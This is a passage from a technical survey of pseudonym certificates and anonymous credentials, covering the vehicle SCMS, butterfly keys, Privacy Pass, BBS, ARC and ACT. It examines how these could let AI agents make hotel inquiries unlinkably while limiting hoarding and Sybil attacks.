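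Brecht and colleagues identify other pairs that could learn too much by sharing information. The certificate authority and either linkage authority could link a car's certificates, as could the two linkage authorities. The proxy's operator and the registration authority could work out where a car was when it made its request. The two members of each pair therefore have to belong to separate organizations, and the body that investigates misbehavior has to be separate from all of them.

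The registration authority mixes the requests because the certificate authority could otherwise guess that twenty requests arriving in a row came from one car. In the proof of concept, it shuffled 10,000 requests at a time, or a day's worth if fewer than 10,000 arrived that day. The shuffling comes after the split into single-certificate requests. If the 10,000 are single-certificate requests, a batch could cover 500 cars that each want 20 certificates for one week, but fewer than ten cars that each want a year's supply. How well the shuffling hides a car therefore depends partly on how far ahead cars order.

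Dividing the work takes extra messages and organizations. In *Network-efficient authenticated pseudonym-based V2X communications with constant revocation costs*, Trabucco, Marchetti and colleagues propose a simpler design in which each car sends one master public key to a single certificate authority, which derives all the car's later keys from it. Every message is slightly smaller because certificates no longer need a linkage value, but the authority can work out a car's real identity from any of its certificates, even if nobody has accused the car of anything.

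### Butterfly keys

A three-year supply is more than 3,000 certificates, each with its own key pair. Ordinarily, a car would have to generate all those keys and upload them over an unreliable connection. With butterfly key expansion, it instead sends one public key for signing, and the authorities derive as many public keys as they need from it without learning any private key. Engineers call the car's original key the caterpillar key, the registration authority's version the cocoon key, and the one in the finished certificate the butterfly key.

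The method uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Everyone starts from the same point, G. Adding G to itself a times to get aG is quick, even for an enormous a, but as far as anyone knows, recovering a from aG is infeasible on ordinary computers. The number a can therefore be a private key, and the point A = aG its public key. Someone who knows only A can choose any number b and add bG to A to get a new public key. If she tells the owner b, he can add it to a to get the matching private key, because aG + bG = (a + b)G.

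Butterfly keys apply this step twice:

1. The car chooses a secret number a. It sends the registration authority A = aG and an expansion function f, which produces a different random-looking number f(i) for each certificate i.
2. For each certificate, the registration authority computes the cocoon key Bᵢ = A + f(i)G and sends it to the certificate authority.
3. The certificate authority picks a random number cᵢ and puts the butterfly key Bᵢ + cᵢG in the certificate. It sends cᵢ to the car in encrypted form.
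4. The car computes the private key a + f(i) + cᵢ.

For example, let a = 5, f(1) = 9 and f(2) = 3. The registration authority computes the cocoon keys 14G and 8G. If the certificate authority then picks 7 and 11, the two certificates contain 21G and 19G, and the car's private keys are 21 and 19. Anyone could work backward from numbers this small, but the real ones have up to 78 digits. Even if the two authorities worked together, they would know f(i) and cᵢ but not a, so they could not compute the car's private keys.

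Each addition prevents one of the authorities from linking a car's certificates. Without f(i)G, the certificate authority would receive the same A for every certificate and know that they all belonged to one car. Adding cᵢG prevents the registration authority, which computed the cocoon keys, from recognizing them in the certificates that cars broadcast.

The registration authority also delivers the certificates but must not be able to read them, so the car sends a second caterpillar key, for encryption, which the registration authority expands in the same way. The certificate authority encrypts each certificate, together with its cᵢ, under a different key from this series, because reusing one key would show which certificates belonged together. The certificate authority also signs each encrypted package. Otherwise a dishonest employee at the registration authority could substitute an encryption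 key of his own, read the certificate, and encrypt it again for the car.

*The Unified Butterfly Effect* (Simplicio, Cominetti and colleagues, 2018) shows how to use one caterpillar key for both purposes, which cuts the processing and bandwidth needed to issue certificates by up to half. Butterfly keys are now part of an American standard, IEEE 1609.2.1, and Chen and colleagues report that the European standards body ETSI has adopted them too. Because quantum computers could break elliptic-curve keys, Chen and colleagues propose a scheme that works with any kind of key. *Multivariate Cryptography-Based Anonymous Certificate Scheme* (2026) instead keeps the two expansions but changes the mathematics.

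### What the security proof covers

In 2018 Brecht and colleagues gave an informal proof that someone who collects many butterfly public keys cannot compute any of the private keys. The proof did not settle whether a dishonest authority could link the keys. *Provable Security Analysis of Butterfly Key Mechanism Protocol in IEEE 1609.2.1 Standard* (Boldyreva, Kumar and Sun, 2024) gave the first formal analysis of the protocol, including its privacy.

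The privacy definition is a game in which the attacker controls one of the authorities, knows everything that authority knows, and deals with two honest cars. The attacker then receives two keys and must decide whether they belong to the same car. The protocol protects privacy if no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than guessing.

An attacker who controls only the certificate authority can't tell which car a certificate belongs to, provided the registration authority shuffles the requests honestly. An attacker who controls only the registration authority can't either, as long as one certificate authority serves all the cars. If there are two certificate authorities, a dishonest registration authority can send all of one car's requests to the first and all of another car's requests to the second. The issuer's signature on each certificate then shows which of the two cars it belongs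 to. An attacker who controls both the registration authority and the certificate authority can link every certificate to its car.

The protocol protects signatures better than privacy. Even an attacker who controls both authorities can't sign a message with an honest car's key, although they can issue certificates for their own keys.

To prove these results, Boldyreva and colleagues had to make small changes to the protocol. In the standard, the certificate authority adds cᵢG to the cocoon key. In their version, it first hashes cᵢ together with the cocoon key and uses the result in place of cᵢ, so that a dishonest authority gains nothing by choosing cᵢ cleverly. They also added checks to the encryption scheme that reject the curve's zero point, which let them prove that a package encrypted for one key won't open with another. They know of no attack on the original protocol. Like many proofs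 in cryptography, theirs treats the cipher and the hash function as ideal.

Boldyreva and colleagues expect each carmaker to hire one certificate provider, with one registration authority and one certificate authority. This would prevent the attack that uses two certificate authorities, but the issuer's signature could then narrow a car down to the makes that provider serves. If the provider runs both authorities, the privacy of its customers' cars also depends on two departments of one company not combining their records. Brecht and colleagues wanted the two authorities to be separate organizations.

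### Why each car gets twenty certificates a week

An earlier American field test, the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, used certificates that were each valid for one specific five-minute period. A car needs 12 × 24 × 365 = 105,120 of these a year, and because many cars rarely connect to the system, it might have to store enough for three years. The average American commutes for less than an hour a day, so more than 95% of the certificates would expire unused while the car was parked.

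Brecht and colleagues instead give each car at least 20 certificates for each week, all valid for that whole week. Each car therefore needs at least 1,040 certificates a year (20 × 52), which accounts for the planned total of about 300 billion a year.

| | Five-minute certificates | Twenty a week |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates per car per year | 105,120 | 1,040 |
| Three-year supply | 315,360 | 3,120 |
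| Longest time over which one certificate can link a car's messages | 5 minutes | 1 week |
| Identities a car can use at once | 1 | 20 |

The smaller supply reduces privacy somewhat. Someone who drives for an hour a day and changes certificates every five minutes needs a certificate 84 times a week, so each of the week's 20 certificates comes up about four times. A receiver that picks up the same certificate on Monday and on Thursday can link the two trips. The following week the car has 20 new certificates, so the receiver can no longer use the old ones to link its trips.

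It also makes a Sybil attack possible, because an attacker who takes over one car can pose as 20 cars. *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) gives the example of false hazard warnings. A system that ignores one report of an obstacle may act on several that agree. The registration authority limits the attacker to 20 identities by refusing to issue a second set for the same week. But the paper points out that a car could obtain more by asking several certificate authorities, which neither the American design nor its European counterpart had accounted for.

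Some researchers would allow each car only one valid pseudonym at a time. *Security and Privacy in Vehicular Social Networks* (2020) describes several ways to enforce this. A tamper-proof chip can control how a car uses its pseudonyms. A single issuer can record which pseudonyms each car has received and make sure their validity periods don't overlap. If there are several issuers, an identity provider can give the car a ticket that works only once and only at one issuer, without learning which issuer that is.

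*Scaling Pseudonymous Authentication for Large Mobile Systems* (2019) enforces the same limit when cars request pseudonyms as they need them, even across regions. Because many copies of the issuing service can run at once in the cloud, the design also guards against a dishonest car that repeats a request in the hope that different copies will each grant it.

### Do agents need butterfly keys?

An agent is online whenever it is working, so it doesn't need to store years of certificates. It can also generate 20 key pairs and upload them in moments. Agents therefore mostly don't need butterfly keys.

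The traveler's agent could make a new key pair for each hotel. It would encrypt each public key for the certificate authority, together with a fresh key for the reply, and send the packages through the registration authority. The registration authority would check the enrollment certificate, count the packages, and pass them on, unable to read them, to the certificate authority, which would read them without knowing where they came from. As in the SCMS, neither authority alone could link the traveler's certificates.

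This simpler method would also need a safeguard. An agent that supplies its own public keys could copy someone else's key and request a certificate for it. If the traveler signed a message confirming that she had paid a deposit, the owner of the agent that copied her key could attach his own certificate to her message and claim the room. Brecht and colleagues call this a misbinding attack. They prevent it by having each signature cover both the message and the certificate, so her signature fails if anyone swaps the certificate.

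### Who would enroll an agent

A car leaves the factory once, and its manufacturer can vouch for it. An agent instance may exist for only ten minutes, and its operator may start thousands of others the same day. If each instance needed its own enrollment certificate, the enrollment authority would have to take part in almost every task an agent began. It makes more sense to enroll the operator or the principal and let the instances use that enrollment.

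*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) proposes a directory of agents. Like the SCMS, it has a registration authority and a certificate authority, but its certificates tie each key to the agent's name and can include its organization. The SCMS has a similar type, the identification certificate, for when a vehicle needs to show what it is, such as to enter a closed road. Such a certificate would suit the Alder's agent but not the traveler's.

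China has built a national system that divides enrollment between two government bodies. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (July 2026), He, Shan and colleagues described it as complete and due to open to the public in the third quarter of the year. Several of them work for institutions involved in the system. A person first proves her identity, partly through a face check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry sends the State Information Center a reference number for her but not her name, and the Center links that number to the public key of each agent she registers. The ministry therefore can't tell which agents are hers, while the Center can tell that they belong to the same person but not who she is. A hotel dealing with one of her agents learns only that a verified person or organization is responsible for it.

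The hotels could still pool the traveler's inquiries, because each agent uses one public identifier everywhere. He and colleagues acknowledge that services could combine their records on an agent, and that the appointments an agent books for one household may reveal whose agent it is. They also stress that nothing technical stops the state from compelling both bodies to hand over their records. The SCMS has the same weakness, since anyone who could compel both the registration authority and the certificate authority could link a car's certificates. Its advantage is that cars keep changing their pseudonyms, so recipients can't easily link a car's messages.

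### Small developers and shuffling

A registration authority that received a million certificate requests a day would fill a batch of 10,000 in about 14 minutes. A small developer running its own authority for 40 customers, whose agents each need five certificates a day, would take a full day to collect 200 requests, and those would come from only 40 people. Ordering certificates a day ahead would solve the delay but wouldn't add anyone to the group. Shuffling wouldn't help a traveler who runs her own agent and registration authority, because every request would be hers.

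If the small developer also had its own certificate authority, the Alder could tell from that authority's signature that the inquiry came from one of those 40 customers. Boldyreva and colleagues' attack with two certificate authorities needs a dishonest registration authority, but among agents the same leak could arise just because every developer issued its own certificates.

Developers could avoid this by sharing one registration authority and one certificate authority. The certificates would then have to leave out the operator's name, or the hotels could still sort inquiries by developer. The Alder would learn only that an approved operator was responsible, and would need another way to find out which one if something went wrong. In return, customers of small developers and people who run their own agents would be hidden in the same large group as everyone else.

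Separate authorities protect the traveler from the hotels and from the organizations that issue certificates. But nothing in this system protects her from the company that hosts her agent, which can usually read the agent's conversations.

### Limiting names when software can be copied

The rule of one pseudonym at a time would be too strict for agents. A car is in only one place at a time, but the traveler's agent may write to 20 hotels in the same minute, and it needs a different name for each to keep the inquiries from being linked. An honest agent can need as many names at once as a dishonest one. With 20 valid certificates, the hoarder could reserve two rooms under each, taking 40 rooms while appearing to be 20 small parties.

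For cars, hardware limits the number of names, because getting another 20 requires another certified radio unit. Agents have no such limit, and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) observes that no current standard guarantees that two agents are independent. Systems that use biometrics or social connections to check whether each account belongs to a different human don't help, because agents have neither.

According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents. Security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind them, or roughly one for every 88 agents. Running many agents isn't necessarily dishonest, but it makes the number of agents a poor guide to the number of people.

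Giving newcomers less influence only partly protects against an attacker who creates many identities. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for how agents can maintain shared knowledge, gives every new identity the minimum weight w. An attacker with m identities therefore gains influence at most proportional to m × w. According to the paper, this can still exceed the influence of established members, because a program can create thousands of agents. If a newcomer's vote counted for a hundredth of an established member's, a thousand newcomers would outvote nine established members.

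A limit works better if it applies to something hard to copy, such as the verified person or company that Lin and colleagues require behind every agent. But verification alone doesn't limit the number of agents. In the Chinese system, a person who passes the identity check once can register any number of them. Other real-name systems have also led to black markets in verified people, and He and colleagues expect the same here.

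A registration authority could set the limit itself, because it sees the enrollment certificate behind each request. It might allow every verified person twenty names a night, however many agents she runs, and the hotels would never learn which twenty were hers. That would be just enough for a traveler who contacts twenty hotels. A travel agency with a thousand clients would need a larger allowance, and the hoarder would probably apply as a travel agency to get one. If there were several registration authorities, they would also need something like the single-use tickets proposed for cars, to stop the hoarder from collecting an allowance from each.

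*AgentValve* (2026), a design for payments between agents, assumes that an attacker can create as many names as it wants. It relies on limits to the capacity that honest agents extend to the attacker, not on limits to names. A deposit on each reservation would work similarly, because the hoarder would pay the same total for forty rooms under forty names as under one.

All these certificate schemes still need issuers that could link the traveler's names if they pooled their records. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) outlines a way to avoid this. The traveler would generate her own set of names and register only a short number computed from the whole set. At each hotel her agent would show one name, with a zero-knowledge proof that it belonged to a registered, unrevoked set. The proof wouldn't reveal which set, so even the register's operator couldn't tell that two of the names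 were hers.

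## Anonymous credentials: proving a right without showing a name

A car's pseudonym certificates are unlinkable only while the authorities that issue them keep their records separate. Anonymous credentials don't depend on that separation, because the issuer helps to make the credential but never sees what the holder later shows. The traveler's inquiries would stay unlinkable even if the issuer gave all its records to the Alder, the Birch and the Cedar.

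### Signing a message without seeing it

The oldest method is the blind signature, which Chaum invented in the early 1980s. He compared it to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The holder seals a slip inside, the issuer signs the outside, and the carbon copies the signature onto the slip. The holder can then show anyone the signed slip, which the issuer has never seen.

The digital version uses remainders. Suppose an issuer publishes the numbers n = 33 and e = 3 and keeps d = 7 secret. To sign a number, it raises the number to the 7th power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. To check a signature, anyone can cube it, divide by 33, and see whether the remainder is the original number. The traveler's agent can get a signature on the number 5 without revealing it:

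1. The agent picks a secret blinding factor, 2, and cubes it to get 8. It multiplies 5 by 8 to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and sends 7 to the issuer.
2. The issuer raises 7 to the 7th power, which gives 823,543. The remainder is 28, and the issuer sends it back.
3. The agent divides 28 by its blinding factor and gets 14.
4. The agent shows the Alder 5 and 14. The Alder cubes 14 to get 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, so the signature is valid.

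This works because raising 8 to the 7th power undoes the cubing and gives back 2. The issuer's reply is therefore 2 times the signature on 5, and the agent divides by 2 to get the signature.

The issuer saw 7 and 28, and the Alder saw 5 and 14. They can't link the two pairs by comparing them, because the 7 could have come from a different message. An agent that wanted a signature on 10 and picked 16 as its blinding factor would also have sent 7. Real systems use numbers of more than 600 digits, and for practically every message there is a blinding factor that would have produced what the issuer saw. Even with unlimited computing power, the issuer could not tell which blinding factor the agent had used.

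An issuer that can't read the message can't check any claims in it. The message is therefore just a random serial number, and the key used to sign it shows what the credential certifies. For example, an issuer might use one key only for agents whose operators it has vetted.

### Tokens that work once

Privacy Pass is an internet standard that uses blind signatures to make admission tokens. According to Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026), it began in 2018 as a way to reduce the number of CAPTCHAs that users of the Tor anonymity network faced from Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attack.

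Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how the tokens could limit how many requests an agent makes. The traveler would log in to the company that hosts her agent, and the company would let her collect, say, 100 tokens an hour from an issuer. Each token is a serial number with a blind signature. Her agent would attach a token to every request, and the hotel would check the signature and that it hadn't seen the serial number before. The hosting company would have a reason to enforce the limit, because an issuer could stop trusting a company that let its users take too many tokens.

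Cloudflare sees three drawbacks. Issuing each token takes about half a kilobyte of messages, which adds up for a busy agent. The agent can't show the same token to two hotels, because they could match the serial numbers, so a limit of 100 has to cover all hotels together. And nobody can withdraw tokens that an agent already holds, even if the Alder catches it misbehaving.

### One credential, many showings

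With a multi-use credential, the issuer signs a list of facts once, and the holder can prove selected facts from it as often as she likes. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (Slamanig, 2025) calls this selective disclosure. The traveler's credential might state that a vetted operator runs her agent, that the agent may spend $600, and that the permission lasts until Friday. The Alder might need only the first of these.

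BBS signatures, named after Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, are a common way to build such credentials. They use the same kind of elliptic-curve points as butterfly keys. The fixed points G, H₁, H₂ and so on are public, and the issuer has a private key x.

- **Issuing.** The issuer writes the facts as numbers m₁, m₂, … and adds up M = G + m₁H₁ + m₂H₂ + …. It then picks a random number e and computes A = M/(e + x), where dividing means multiplying by the inverse. The credential consists of A, e and the facts. Only someone who knows x can compute A for a new list.
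- **Showing.** The agent picks a new random number r and sends A′ = rA and B′ = rM − eA′. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that it formed B′ correctly from a list containing the facts it is revealing. The other facts stay hidden.
- **Checking.** The hotel checks the proof and tests whether B′ = xA′, which is true only if the issuer signed the list. With an operation called a pairing, the hotel can do this using the issuer's public key.

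Because r is different each time, A′ at the Alder and A′ at the Birch look like two unrelated random points. The disclosed facts can still link the two showings. As Slamanig points out, a holder is hidden only among people who could reveal the same facts, so disclosing an unusual spending limit to the dollar would remove much of the protection.

The agent can keep the limit hidden by proving only that it falls within a range. To show that a limit of $600 covers a bill of $450, it proves that the difference, 150, is not negative. In binary, 150 is 128 + 16 + 4 + 2. The agent hides each binary digit separately, proves that each is either 0 or 1, and proves that the number they form equals the hidden limit minus 450. A negative difference would fail because these digits can't form a negative number. The hotel learns that the limit covers the bill, but not by how much.

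BBS requires issuers to adopt a new kind of signature, but another approach leaves the issuer's system unchanged and puts all the new work on the holder. She already has an ordinary signed document, such as a digital driver's license, and her device proves in zero knowledge that a recognized issuer signed it and that it meets the hotel's conditions. Longfellow, a scheme from Google, works this way. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose using it for web agents, but only once per site in each period, because general proofs of this kind take far more computing and data than purpose-built credentials. After that proof, the site would issue the agent an anonymous credential that takes less computing and data to use for later requests.

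### Counting uses without recognizing the user

A credential that works any number of times, with no two uses linkable, would suit the hoarder very well. It could reserve forty rooms with one credential, and each reservation would look like a different guest. A rate-limited credential prevents this by making every use produce a tag:

tag = F(s, site, i)

Here s is a secret number inside the credential, "site" is the name of the hotel, and i is a counter that runs from 1 to the limit k. The function F always gives the same result for the same inputs, but its results look random to anyone who doesn't know s. With each use, the agent sends the tag and proves in zero knowledge that a signed credential contains s, that it computed the tag from s, and that i is between 1 and k. The hotel keeps a list of the tags it has received and refuses any repeats.

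With k = 2, the tags might look like this:

| Use | Counter | Tag at the Alder | Tag at the Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7304 | 2291 |
| Second | 2 | 1186 | 9057 |
| Third | 1 or 2 again | 7304 or 1186 | 2291 or 9057 |

A third use at the Alder must repeat a tag, because the agent has no unused counter left that it can prove is in range. The Alder can't link the tags 7304 and 1186 to each other or to anything at the Birch. The issuer must not know s, or it could compute every tag and follow the traveler from hotel to hotel.

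*Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies a version called ARC. The agent generates the secret and sends it only in encrypted form to the issuer, which certifies it without decrypting it. When the agent shows the credential, it also hides the counter, because a hotel that saw "use 17" followed by "use 18" could guess that both came from the same agent.

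Yun and colleagues warn that reusing a counter value breaks the holder's privacy, since anyone can see that the two tags are equal. Agents could easily do this by accident. If an operator starts two copies of the traveler's agent from the same saved state, both will start counting at 1. The Alder will refuse the second copy and learn that it has the same holder as the first. The copies need to share a counter or divide the range of values between them.

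### Credits instead of a fixed limit

*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) specifies ACT, a scheme that keeps a balance inside the credential. To spend 3 credits out of 10, the agent reveals a random serial number and proves that the hidden balance is at least 3. The issuer checks that the serial number is new and returns a fresh credential worth 7, with a new serial number that it can't see. The issuer learns that someone spent 3 credits, but not that the balance was 10.

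This gives the issuer more control than a fixed limit does. The issuer can refuse to return the remaining balance, which makes the credential unusable without identifying anyone. It can also deduct more for some requests than for others. Cloudflare suggests that harmless requests should take little or nothing from an agent's balance, while suspicious ones should use it up quickly. In *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, a presentation to the standards group, Schlesinger reported that Cloudflare and Google were exploring the tokens as a way to limit AI agents.

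An agent can use a credit token for only one request at a time, because it must wait for the change. This limits an attacker, but it also slows a traveler whose agent is writing to twenty hotels, unless the agent has a separate token for each.

Cloudflare measured the overhead of all these schemes in October 2025. The table totals Cloudflare's figures for issuing and using enough credentials for 1,000 requests. VOPRF is a variant of Privacy Pass that replaces the blind signature with a function that only the issuer can compute.

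| Scheme | Server time | Data sent | Who can check it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass, blind signatures | 2.7 seconds | 812 KB | Anyone | Standard |
| Privacy Pass, VOPRF | 0.16 seconds | 160 KB | Holders of the issuer's private key | Standard |
| ARC | 0.74 seconds | 289 KB | Holders of the issuer's private key | Abandoned in July 2026 |
| ACT | 1.8 seconds | 2,008 KB | Holders of the issuer's private key | Draft |

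The later version of ARC also hides the counter, so it has more overhead than the measured version shown in the table. Even so, none of the schemes takes more than about 3 milliseconds of server time per request, which hardly matters when a language model then takes seconds to generate the reply. Credit tokens need the most data because each request includes a range proof.

A bigger obstacle for hotels is that ARC and ACT require the issuer's private key to check a credential. This is faster than using a pairing, but anyone who has the key can also create credentials, so an issuer could not safely give it to every hotel. Cloudflare can use these schemes for the websites behind its own network because it both issues and checks the credentials. Independent hotels would need a shared service to check them. A later working version of the draft by Schlesinger and Katz adds a pairing-based variant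 whose credentials anyone can verify, although a hotel would still have to ask the issuer to return any unspent credits as change.

### Choosing a limit for the hoarder

Suppose the three hotels accept unpaid reservations only from agents with a rate-limited credential, and set k = 2 at each hotel for each night. An agent can then hold at most six rooms a night with one credential, so the hoarder needs seven credentials to hold forty.

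The "site" that goes into the tag can be any text that everyone agrees on, such as "hotels in this city, night of October 3". If the hotels use that text, the limit of two applies to all of them together, and the hoarder needs 20 credentials for its forty rooms. The hotels have to share their lists of tags, but the lists reveal nothing about honest guests. If the traveler holds a room at the Alder and another at the Birch while she decides, her two tags look unrelated.

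Inquiries need a separate and much higher limit, or none, because an honest agent makes so many of them. Some honest customers will also exceed any sensible limit on reservations. Someone organizing a family reunion may want ten rooms, and would have to pay a deposit or give a name for the eight over the limit of two. Under ARC, a traveler who cancels loses one of her two uses, because a counter can't go backward. With credits, the issuer could give her a new credit when she cancels in time or checks in.

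*Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (2026), by Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier of Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, gives a formula for how much access an attacker can still get. If the attacker can make X requests before a site cuts off a credential, and can obtain E independent endorsements to exchange for credentials, its total access is X × E. With X = 2 and E = 20, the hoarder gets forty rooms. The hotels control X, but E depends on whoever issues the endorsements.

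The hoarder is as anonymous as everyone else as long as it stays within its limit. The Alder can't ban it or look up what it did last week. Rescorla and Barnes accept this deliberately, and say their system doesn't support deny lists or audits of an agent's behavior. The system can keep one agent from making a thousand reservations, but not from making two in bad faith every night. Cutting off such an agent requires a way to revoke an anonymous credential, and billing its operator requires something like a group signature, which an authority can trace to its signer.

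### Who gets a credential

A limit per credential works only if someone also limits the number of credentials. Apple's version of Privacy Pass relies on the device for this, and a user gets tokens if Apple's hardware confirms that she is running approved software. Mozilla objects that if such systems spread, people would have to buy expensive hardware from a few manufacturers and accept their choice of software to use the web. The objection is even stronger for agents, because many run in data centers and have no phone that could confirm what software they are running.

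Mozilla's proposal, PACT, would let any organization vouch for people if it can offer something hard to obtain in bulk, such as a paid subscription, a phone number or a long-standing account. An organization that vouches is called an Anchor, and each site chooses which Anchors to accept. MoLE develops the same idea into a set of draft standards. An agent could use an endorsement that its principal had earned, or its operator could become an Anchor and vouch for its own agents.

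Rescorla and Barnes suggest that Anchors for web agents might check that an operator is a registered company, or charge it $100. If the hoarder had to register separately for each of its 20 credentials, it would pay $2,000. That might deter a prankster, but perhaps not a competitor that wants to spoil a big weekend.

Accepting many Anchors raises E, because one person may have a phone number, three subscriptions and two email accounts. Personhood credentials are meant to prevent this. An issuer gives each person at most one, after, for example, checking a passport or scanning an iris. The holder can prove to any site that she is a person without revealing who she is. An agent could use its principal's credential, so a limit of two rooms would apply to each person, however many agents she ran.

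People without passports would have trouble getting such a credential, and some people would refuse an iris scan. If several issuers offered personhood credentials independently, one person could collect one from each. A travel agency isn't a person, so it would have to use its clients' credentials or get a different kind. Personhood credentials therefore suit agents that work for individuals better than agents that work for companies.

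### What the issuer still learns

An issuer usually knows who enrolls and may have the traveler's name, card number and sign-up date. With a blind signature or a BBS credential, the issuer doesn't learn where she uses the credential, even if every hotel cooperates. Slamanig treats this protection against collusion between issuers and verifiers as the most realistic standard for unlinkability.

The issuer's name can itself reveal private information. If the traveler's endorsement came from a cancer patients' association, the Alder could infer that she has cancer, which her agent had been careful not to mention. PACT and MoLE therefore let the agent prove that one of the Anchors on the hotel's list vouched for it without revealing which one.

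Hiding the Anchor means the hotel can't give a better starting allowance to people whose bank vouched for them than to people with a free email account, because the difference would reveal the Anchor. Mozilla concludes that sites would have to set the starting allowance to suit the weakest Anchor on the list, and raise it for agents that behave well. Hiding the Anchor also makes it harder to notice when one has become careless. Mozilla suggests having agents submit encrypted reports of which Anchor they used. Several servers would combine these reports into an abuse rate for each Anchor without reading any single report.

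A dishonest issuer or hotel can also use keys to weaken a user's anonymity. Rescorla and Barnes point out that an Anchor could sign each user's endorsement with a different key, which would then identify her. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) note in *MoLE Protocols* that a hotel could pad its list with invented Anchors, so that the traveler thinks she is hidden among the customers of fifty organizations when only one exists. Agents need a public record of keys to check that everyone else sees the same ones.

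An attacker who takes over the issuer can also create unlimited credentials. *Unlinkable and Decentralized Credential Management for Agentic AI* (2026) proposes B-CM, a system for agents on edge devices that combines anonymous credentials with a blockchain to avoid relying on one central manager. In tests, generating the distributed key took 8.35 seconds and issuing a credential took 9.7 milliseconds. B-CM makes it harder for one corrupt manager to break the system, but someone still has to choose the members of its blockchain, Hyperledger Fabric, which admits only approved members.

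### Lending, selling and delegating

A hotel can't tell whether the agent showing an anonymous credential is the one that received it, so the hoarder could pay 19 people who have no travel plans to lend theirs. Rescorla and Barnes describe a milder form of the problem, in which two agents that visit different sites swap their unused allowances.

To discourage people from lending credentials, designers can store the secret in a chip that won't release it. An owner can still let someone else use the chip remotely, though, and breaking one chip model may let attackers copy many credentials. Designers can also base all of a person's credentials on the same secret, so that lending one means lending them all. The rate limit, k, helps too, because a lender gives up her own use of whatever she lends. But that matters little to someone who never stays in hotels, so the limit can make hoarding harder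 but can't prevent it.

Agents also normally work with borrowed credentials. The traveler wants her agent to use hers, and Schlesinger and colleagues intend this kind of lending in MoLE. There, a site can't tell from the credential whether the user or her agent is acting, and the user's standing suffers if the agent misbehaves. But her agent may hand part of the job to a subagent from another company. If the subagent receives the secret, it can use up her whole allowance and ruin her standing everywhere the credential is accepted.

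Her agent could keep the secret and answer on the subagent's behalf. The Alder sends a challenge, the subagent forwards it, and her agent returns a proof that works only for that challenge. The subagent can then do nothing without her agent's permission, but her agent has to stay online. Single-use Privacy Pass tokens are simpler. Her agent can hand over three of them, so the subagent can waste at most three. A token doesn't specify what the subagent may buy, so it can't replace the signed limits on price and dates.

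Cryptographers have also designed delegatable credentials, which let a holder use her credential to issue a narrower one. The Alder could check the chain from the issuer to the subagent without learning who was in it. That would close the gap that *AI Identity* found in current standards, without giving the hotels a shared ID that they could match. None of the drafts for web agents includes delegatable credentials yet.

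### Few services accept them

Slamanig observes that anonymous credentials are still not widely used after about 25 years of research. The exceptions are mostly closed systems. Mozilla lists Apple's Private Relay and Private Cloud Compute, Chrome's IP address protection, and the search engine Kagi. In each case, a few parties agreed in advance on who would issue tokens and who would accept them.

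A small hotel can't start such a system alone. Rescorla and Barnes expect that agents wouldn't bother to register with a small site that ran its own scheme. A company that supplies booking software to thousands of hotels could start one, much as Cloudflare could for the websites it protects. Under Mozilla's plan, visitors without a credential would get today's CAPTCHAs and login pages. A site could therefore start using credentials before most visitors have them, but an agent without one would have to open an account, and so use a lasting name again.

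The open standards are at an early stage. In July 2026, the MoLE protocols were a first draft that still lacked rules for replacing keys and much of the security analysis.

### Preparing for quantum computers

A large quantum computer could solve the problems that nearly all of these schemes rest on. It could factor the n of a blind signature. It could also compute discrete logarithms, that is, recover a from aG, and BBS credentials, ARC, ACT and butterfly keys all depend on that being infeasible.

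Schlesinger and colleagues require MoLE to protect privacy against quantum computers from the start, but not yet to prevent forgery by them. A hotel could store today's messages and analyze them with a quantum computer in twenty years, exposing its users. Nobody can forge a credential until a quantum computer capable of it exists, so issuers can wait until shortly before then to replace their signatures.

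Some existing schemes already meet the privacy requirement. Even a quantum computer can't link a blind signature to the request that produced it, because the blinded value the issuer saw could correspond to practically any message. Schlesinger and Katz state that the unlinkability of ACT also holds regardless of an attacker's computing power. Each credit token has a fresh random serial number, so no value revealed in one use determines a value revealed in the next.

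ARC lacks this protection because all its tags come from one secret. A quantum computer could work back from a tag to the secret and then recognize the holder's other tags. The Privacy Pass working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force adopted ARC in October 2025. It stopped work on it on 22 July 2026 because it couldn't develop "an attractive version of ARC with post-quantum unlinkability", according to the revision history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026). Quantum computers are not expected to break hash functions, so designers could use one to compute the tags instead. But proving in zero knowledge that a hash is correct takes much more computation than proving a statement about curve points.

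Signatures that resist quantum forgery are also larger. The American standard ML-DSA produces signatures of at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature, and an anonymous credential needs a proof about the signature on top of that. An agent on a fast connection could handle tens of kilobytes for each hotel, but a car on a crowded radio channel could not.

Butterfly keys carry their own privacy risk. The registration authority handles every car's certificates in encrypted packages that it can't open today. If it kept copies, it could open them with a quantum computer and link all of a car's past certificates without help from any other authority.

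## What still links an agent's actions when its credentials do not

An anonymous credential stops the hotels from connecting the traveler's inquiries through the credential, but they may still connect them through other evidence, such as the network address behind each message, its wording, and the card used to pay for the room. A credential is unlinkable if comparing two uses of it reveals nothing about whether they had the same holder. The traveler needs to be unlinkable herself, which means that an observer who also considers all the other evidence still can't tell whether the same person made both inquiries.

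Researchers have measured the difference in cars, which can change their certificates but must go on broadcasting where they are.

### Following cars that change certificates

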